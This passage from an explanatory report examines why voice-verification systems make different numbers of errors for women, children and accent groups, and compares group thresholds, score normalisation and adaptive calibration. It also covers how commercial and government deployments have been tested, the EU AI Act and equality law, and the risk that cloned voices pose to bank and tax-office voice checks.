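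Women and the youngest children gain nothing in this comparison because their thresholds stay the same. How separate thresholds affect them depends on the threshold the company used before. If it had used the men's threshold of 0.30 for everyone, a separate threshold for women would protect their accounts better but also refuse more women.

The test is small, with 25 men, 15 women and 100 children. The 15 women form only 105 pairs, so a few pairs of similar voices could have raised the women's threshold. Jain and Wang also chose the thresholds on the test data and grouped the school grades by how similar their best thresholds were. A company would have to set its thresholds using recordings of people other than those it later verifies, so its gains would probably be smaller.

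*What You Train Is What You Get* compared six ways of adjusting thresholds for a related task, detecting faked audio. Each achieved its aim but made another measure worse. When the method of faking differed from the one used to set the thresholds, the software wrongly flagged more than 70% of real speech. None changed the gap in equal error rate (EER) between women and men, because each group's EER is already calculated at that group's own threshold.

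### Knowing or guessing the group

Applying separate thresholds requires knowing which group a person belongs to. Toussaint Hutiri and Ding recommend tuning thresholds to groups or individual speakers, but they point out that group information is usually missing when the system is running and that collecting it may conflict with privacy. This is less of a problem for a bank or call centre, which, as Jain and Wang note, often has the customer's details on file. A verification system checks each caller against a specific profile, so it could store a threshold with that profile at enrolment and would not need to classify the caller.

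A television or smart speaker often has no such file. For these devices, Jain and Wang trained a small neural network to predict gender from the speaker embedding. It has 67,716 parameters, about 1% as many as the verification model, so it adds very little delay. It correctly classified all 40 celebrities in the VoxCeleb1 test, across 4,715 recordings. Jain and Wang did not build a similar classifier for age, although the largest gains were for children.

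Misclassifying speakers' groups reduces accuracy, but separate thresholds can still produce fewer errors than a shared one. Suppose a system has to classify each trial as group A or group C, and the groups are equally large. With a shared threshold of 0.50, the average error rate is 1.2%. With separate thresholds, it is 0.62% if the system classifies every trial correctly, and it exceeds 1.2% only if more than about 21% are misclassified. However, a member of A whom the system misclassifies as C has a 6.7% chance of being refused, compared with 2.3% under the shared threshold.

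Those people would not be a random selection. In the study of trans-feminine voice teachers, gender classifiers gave the same person estimates ranging from almost certainly female to almost certainly male, depending on how she spoke, so her threshold could change from one call to the next. Guessing gender from the caller's voice may also let an impostor get the more lenient threshold by changing how they speak. Storing the threshold with the profile avoids this.

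Separate thresholds may also be unlawful. Because of her sex, a woman would need a higher score than a man to get into her own account. Toussaint Hutiri and Ding note that Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination based on national origin. The same law covers sex, so an employer whose staff log in by voice could face a complaint if it set thresholds by either. An employee might also challenge a shared threshold if it refused one group far more often than another. Whether a threshold is lawful likely depends on the country, the service and the group. A separate setting for children is probably easier to defend than one for women.

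### Normalising scores without group labels

Score normalisation offers a way to adjust for such differences without asking anyone's sex or age. The system compares a speaker's profile with a cohort, a stored set of recordings of other people, to see how high impostors usually score against it. If those scores have an average of μ and a standard deviation of σ, the normalised score is

s′ = (s − μ) / σ

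This version is called Z-norm. T-norm computes μ and σ for the new recording instead of the profile, and S-norm averages the two normalized scores. Accepting a speaker when s′ is above a value t is the same as accepting when s is above μ + t · σ, so Z-norm in effect gives each profile its own threshold.

With t = 2.5, members of A get a threshold of 0.20 + 2.5 × 0.10 = 0.45, and members of B and C get 0.55. These are the best thresholds for A and C, and the system sets them without using group labels. For B, the false accept rate falls to 0.62%, but the false reject rate rises to 6.7%. Normalising by impostor scores alone equalises false accept rates across the groups, so B's poorer separation between genuine and impostor scores results in more false rejects.

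The calculation assumes that the cohort resembles the impostors each person will actually face. If nearly everyone in the cohort has a US accent, it says little about how high an impostor with an Indian accent would score against an Indian customer. Adaptive S-norm, or AS-norm, tries to deal with this by using only the most similar members of the cohort. As *A Unified Uncertainty-Aware Back-End for Speaker Verification* (2026) gives it, the score is

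s′ = ½ · [(s − μₑ)/σₑ + (s − μₜ)/σₜ]

where e stands for the enrolment recording, t for the test recording, and each average and standard deviation comes from the closest cohort members. These will often share the speaker's gender and accent, provided that the cohort includes such people. The paper proposes giving less weight to cohort recordings whose embeddings are uncertain, because AS-norm treats them all as equally reliable.

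Normalisation does not always improve accuracy. *Using the enrollment gallery as evidence* (2026) reports that, in open-set identification at a fixed false accept rate of 1%, Z-norm, T-norm and S-norm each raised the rate of correct identifications by about four percentage points on one collection of recordings. On a second, synthetic collection, they only added noise, because the conditions were so uniform that there was little to correct and the cohort sounded very different from the test recordings.

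The most direct test of whether normalisation makes a system fairer comes from face recognition. In *Score Normalization for Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition*, Linghu, de Freitas Pereira and colleagues (2024) compared error rates by gender and ethnicity in five existing networks at a false accept rate of 0.1%. Ordinary Z-norm and T-norm did not make the systems fairer at this strict setting. Versions that used group labels generally made them fairer without lowering accuracy. One of these restricted the cohort to people of the same group. Linghu and colleagues also found that aligning the groups' impostor scores could push their genuine scores further apart, as happens to group B, so they tested methods that use both kinds of score. Their main methods need a label only for the enrolled person. The result may not carry over to voices, but it suggests that normalisation without labels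 can't be relied on to replace group thresholds.

### Calibration that adapts to the recording

Ordinary calibration doesn't solve the problem either. It usually multiplies every score by one constant and adds another, so a raw score of 0.45 becomes the same number for members of A and C. *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* (2026) argues that, for faces, any single increasing formula keeps scores in the same order and so keeps the disparities at a given threshold. It proposes a formula that changes gradually with the position of the two embeddings. *Post-Comparison Mitigation of Demographic Bias in Face Recognition Using Fair Score Normalization* (2020) had earlier sorted faces into clusters automatically and adjusted scores by each cluster's best threshold. Neither method needs predefined groups.

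For voices, Ferrer, McLaren and Brümmer (2021), in *A Speaker Verification Backend with Robust Performance across Conditions*, developed the adaptive back end that Estevez and Ferrer later tested on accents. It calculates

calibrated score = α · s + β

but α and β depend on the two recordings. The system derives them from the length of the speech and from six numbers that it extracts from each embedding. Nobody tells it what those numbers should represent. Training requires labels for speakers and recording sessions, and the system learns whatever description of the recording makes its scores most reliable. Ferrer and colleagues name microphone, noise and language among the hidden factors that could matter, and also gender and mother tongue.

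Ferrer and colleagues' method reduced the penalty for misleading scores by up to 85% compared with a standard back end on test sets unlike the training data. S-norm and AS-norm worked well on familiar kinds of recording but failed on unfamiliar ones, where the standard back end could do worse than guessing. Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that their method's calibration was still imperfect in some conditions.

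The six numbers also seem to contain rough information about the speaker, because they changed impostor scores much less uniformly than genuine ones. The system may therefore be estimating something close to gender or accent without labelling it. That avoids asking customers for the information, but it makes it harder for them to find out whether their sex affected the decision, and it may not resolve the legal objection.

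This kind of adjustment suits a change of language better than a group threshold does, since the same customer may speak different languages on different days. Thienpondt, Desplanques and Demuynck (2021), in *Tackling the Score Shift in Cross-Lingual Speaker Verification by Exploiting Language Information*, found that systems consistently give too low a similarity score to two recordings of one person when the languages differ. They added the output of a language recognition model to the calibration step to compensate for the lower scores.

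Researchers have measured the effect of adaptive calibration on groups of speakers only for accent. In Estevez and Ferrer's test, the adaptive back end outperformed the other two for most accents, even without balanced training data. Balancing the training data produced the larger improvement, but it required nationality labels during training and did not help an accent missing from the data. A system can run without labels, but its developers still need enough speakers from each group and a way to check that they have them.

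## Have the products in use been tested, and does any rule require it?

Nearly all the error rates so far come from research models. A bank or tax office uses a commercial product with its own training data, threshold and telephone lines, so research results can't show how often that product refuses women, older customers or people with a particular accent. *Biometric Identification Technologies* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found the same problem across biometrics. It says laboratory studies show that accuracy has improved, especially for face recognition, but knowledge of performance in real use is still incomplete.

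### Microsoft's discontinued service

Microsoft Azure was the only commercial product in Chen and colleagues' 2022 comparison, where it was more accurate for White speakers than for Black and Asian speakers. Microsoft's *What is speaker recognition?* announced that the service would close on 30 September 2025, so nobody can now repeat the test to see whether those gaps had narrowed. Even before the closure, an outside audit would have been hard to arrange because, according to Microsoft's *Limited Access to Speaker Recognition*, only registered customers who worked directly with the company's account teams could use the service, and only for the purpose they had registered.

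Microsoft's *Characteristics and limitations of Speaker Recognition* says the company tested the service by gender, ethnicity and age, but gives no results. It reports "observable differences" between languages on some datasets, but not which languages did worse or by how much. Microsoft had not tested the service on anyone under 18 or on people with speech disorders. The company disclosed more about its speech-to-text software. Its *Speech-to-text fairness information* describes assessments by age and gender.

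Microsoft advised its customers to run their own tests, adjust the default threshold of 0.5 and check whether some groups had higher error rates. It suggested starting with 50 speakers and 20 trials each, which is far too few to compare groups. If all 1,000 trials were genuine and trials from the same person had a correlation of 0.2, as assumed earlier, the 200 trials from ten speakers in one group would give only as much information as about 42 independent trials. A false reject rate of 5% for that group would have a margin of error of nearly seven percentage points.

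### Banks and tax offices

Banks' own figures cover fraud and scale more than errors. According to Identity Week's *Lloyds Halifax and Bank of Scotland to use Voice ID*, Lloyds Banking Group described its testing before launch as significant and said it included a pilot of over 50,000 customers. A pilot of that size could have established whether this product's error rates differed by gender. If half the customers were women and each made one genuine call, Lloyds could have measured a false reject rate of 3% for women to within about 0.2 percentage points. Even for a group of 500 customers, the margin of error would have been about 1.5 percentage points.

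HSBC UK (2021) said its system had more than 2.8 million active users and had prevented almost £249 million of attempted fraud in a year. This is the bank's own estimate, and it doesn't measure how often the system refuses genuine customers.

The UK tax authority, HMRC, has published an assessment of how its voice verification system affects different groups. HMRC first used voice checks in 2017 and introduced a new enrolment process in 2025. Callers who agree to enrol can pass security on later calls by saying "my voice is my password". According to HMRC's *Voice Biometrics Project* (2025), the rollout began in July with the income tax line for employees and was due to reach five lines by late November. The assessment found "no evidence" of specific impacts by race or sex and did not recommend a fuller study, but it reports no error rates and no test that could have produced such evidence.

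The assessment does identify other effects. Some disabled people may be unable to record a voice print. The system works only in English and excludes anyone under 18. HMRC can keep a voice print for seven years, and it recognises that a customer may undergo gender reassignment in that time. That customer has to withdraw consent, wait for the voice print to be deleted overnight and call again to record a new one. Anyone the system can't serve answers security questions instead, which greatly reduces the harm from false rejects but does not reduce the harm from false accepts. On age, the assessment covers only the change from childhood to adulthood, and does not discuss older customers or adults whose voices change while HMRC stores their voice prints.

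The Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group's *Briefing note on the ethical issues arising from the public sector use* (2025), published a month earlier to advise the Home Office, takes a different view of race and sex. HMRC was the only current user of the technology that the group could find in the UK public sector. Citing Chen and colleagues, the briefing says that voice systems show disparities by both race and sex, and that the networks in that study extracted fewer features from the voices of women and non-white people than from those of white men. That is a poor description of the study, whose five research models all performed better for women. The briefing is therefore weak evidence of a problem at HMRC, though HMRC's assessment is equally weak evidence against one.

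HMRC may already have some of the data it would need to test its system for demographic differences. Its *Voice Identification Privacy Notice* says the system also compares each caller's voice with a generic voice print built from customers' data, "to determine a false positive rate", but doesn't give the rate.

In Australia, Cyber Daily's *Free voice AI can be used for Centrelink fraud* reported in 2023 that 7.1 million people had used the voice system at the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) and 3.8 million had used the one at Centrelink, which pays benefits. The ATO still offered the service in January 2026. Its *Privacy notice* (2026) contains no accuracy figures, but says the office asks for a date of birth at enrolment. The ATO could estimate false rejects by age, without collecting new data, by counting callers who fail the voice check and then prove their identity by answering questions.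 This count would miss people who hang up and wrongly include impostors who knew the answers.

Amazon and Comcast both make voice-controlled devices, but the error rates they report by demographic group come from experimental models and public speech datasets, so they don't show how the companies' products perform in people's homes.

### What NIST publishes for faces but not for voices

Public testing examines demographic differences much more thoroughly in face recognition than in speaker recognition. NIST compares false accept rates across demographic groups for every face recognition algorithm in its continuing test, but its reports on the 2021 speaker evaluation and the telephone challenge give no results by gender. NIST had calculated the 2021 detection costs separately for women and men, so it could have published them with almost no extra work. Results by race or accent would be harder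 to produce, because many of the recordings lack reliable labels.

Published test results don't settle arguments about bias, but they let outsiders check each side's claims. The Security Industry Association's *What Science Really Says About Facial Recognition Accuracy and Bias Concerns* (2021) used NIST's data to argue that the problem is small, because the top 100 algorithms were over 97.25% accurate even for the group they served worst. GAO also drew on NIST's tests but, according to HSToday's *GAO some facial recognition technology could lead to misidentification*, stressed that the technology generally performed better on lighter-skinned men. Both statements can be true, because an accuracy of 97.25% allows about nine times as many errors as the 99.7% that the association gives for leading products overall.

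The US government has also tested a face recognition product as travellers use it. Nextgov's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025) describes trials of airport identity checks in 2023 and 2024 with more than 1,600 volunteers. Taking the picture and matching the face each worked more than 99% of the time, with no significant differences by age, gender, race or skin tone. The process took 23 seconds on average, and the average for every group was within a few seconds of that. The Department of Homeland Security was checking equipment used by one of its own agencies, so this was not an independent audit. Still, a bank could use the same method for telephone calls. Timing the calls would help because a simple count of refusals would miss a caller accepted only on the third attempt.

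### How the EU AI Act treats voice systems

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists remote biometric identification as a high-risk use but excludes systems whose sole purpose is to verify that a person is who they claim to be. Remote biometric identification means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a reference database. The Act's preamble justifies the exclusion on the grounds that verification is likely to have only a minor impact on fundamental rights compared with systems that can process many people's data without their taking part.

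The Act does not give voice examples, but its definitions suggest these results:

| Use of voice recognition | Probable status |
|---|---|
| A bank checks a caller against the profile of the customer she says she is | Verification, not high-risk |
| A smart speaker works out which member of the household gave a command | Probably not remote, because the speaker takes part |
| A bank compares all callers with a list of suspected fraudsters | Arguably remote identification and high-risk |
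| Police or a prison search recorded calls for a suspect's voice | Remote identification, high-risk |

The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to use sufficiently representative data and examine it for bias. Where appropriate, they must also tell the organisations that use a system how accurate it is for specific groups. Regulators can request these figures, but the public may never see them. The Act sets no maximum gap in accuracy between groups. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities.

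None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include remote identification, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

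Hutiri and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the Act increases the pressure on developers to find and reduce bias. This is true for systems that search recordings, but the Act puts little such pressure on developers of verification systems, which are the subject of most audits of group differences. The opinion piece *New anti-deepfake rules ignore a key risk AI creates for banks* (Jakimenko, 2026) criticises the Act for leaving a "gaping hole" where rules about identity verification should be.

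The idea that one-to-one checks have only a minor impact is reasonable for phone banking when customers have another good way to log in, but much less so where a failed check can stop someone's income, as with the Mexican pensioners. In the EU, such a check might count as high-risk under another heading, which covers systems that public authorities use to grant or revoke essential benefits. That would depend on how directly the voice result led to the decision, and the heading probably wouldn't cover a private insurer acting for itself.

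### Equality law and the testing standard

Equality law applies whether or not a system is high-risk. The Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group applies the UK's Equality Act 2010 to voice recognition and names sex, gender reassignment and ethnicity as characteristics that may affect a voice. Public bodies must also consider how their services affect protected groups, which is why HMRC wrote its assessment. This duty does not prescribe how to measure error rates, and HMRC published its assessment without reporting any.

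Data protection law has had more visible effects. HMRC, the UK tax authority, enrolled callers without valid consent during its first two years of voice checks. After a complaint, the data protection regulator ordered it to delete the records concerned, and by May 2019 it had deleted five million. The case concerned permission to hold the data, not how well the system recognised callers.

The ethics group wants operators to prove that their systems are free of bias by either disclosing who is in the training data or testing extensively on a diverse set of people. Disclosure is a much weaker option than testing, because balanced training data has not reliably removed performance gaps in experiments. The group also wants the regulator to have the power to set rules for public and private users. Its recommendations are not binding.

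Brown (2026), in *A biometric system can be accurate and still fail an accessibility test*, points out that some people cannot give a usable sample. Someone whose disability prevents enrolment never makes a genuine attempt, so they are not counted in the false reject rate. A fair test would report how many people in each group tried to enrol and failed.

ISO/IEC 19795-10, the international standard for measuring group differences, is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. The AI Act became law before the standard was published in October 2024 and does not mention it. Developers who follow a harmonised European standard are presumed to comply with the duties in the Act that it covers, but an ISO/IEC standard becomes a harmonised standard only if European standards bodies adopt it and the European Commission lists it. The quickest way to make testing mandatory may be for buyers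 to require it. For example, a tax office could write the standard into its next contract and require the supplier to publish the results.

### Cloned voices

Voice-cloning software has given organisations another reason to reconsider voice checks. IAPP's *Reporter hacks into own bank account using AI-generated voice recording* (2023) describes how a Vice reporter got into his own Lloyds account in February 2023 with a recording made by a free AI tool. A Guardian journalist then did the same with his Centrelink account. YourLifeChoices' *Major security threat in government voice recognition* notes that an attacker would also need the victim's customer number, which might be on discarded mail. Services Australia, which runs Centrelink, replied that voice recognition was "highly secure" and that the agency applied extra tests in unusual circumstances.

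The American Bankers Association's ABA Banking Journal (2024) reported concern that voice was becoming one of the most vulnerable biometrics. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 that accepting a voiceprint as authentication was "crazy", according to Transaction Intelligence's *The Wake-up Call* (2025).

HMRC began its new rollout that same month to help with long phone waits. In its February 2025 privacy notice, it promised customers that voice prints "cannot be replicated or stolen", a claim that is hard to defend after the Lloyds and Centrelink tests. The ethics group advises operators to suspend voice checks if they can't reliably detect fakes.

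If HMRC or the Australian tax office did so, callers would go back to answering security questions. That would be a small loss for most people, but a larger one for somebody with a poor memory, who may have enrolled to avoid the questions, and for a pensioner whose only alternative is a long trip to a branch.

Raising the threshold for a voice check does little against a good clone, which scores about as high as the real customer, and it affects groups unequally. In the earlier invented example, raising the shared threshold from 0.50 to 0.55 adds more than four percentage points to group A's false reject rate but only about half a point to group C's. Software to detect fakes adds another check that genuine customers can fail, and *What You Train Is What You Get* found that the error rates of such software differ between women and men.
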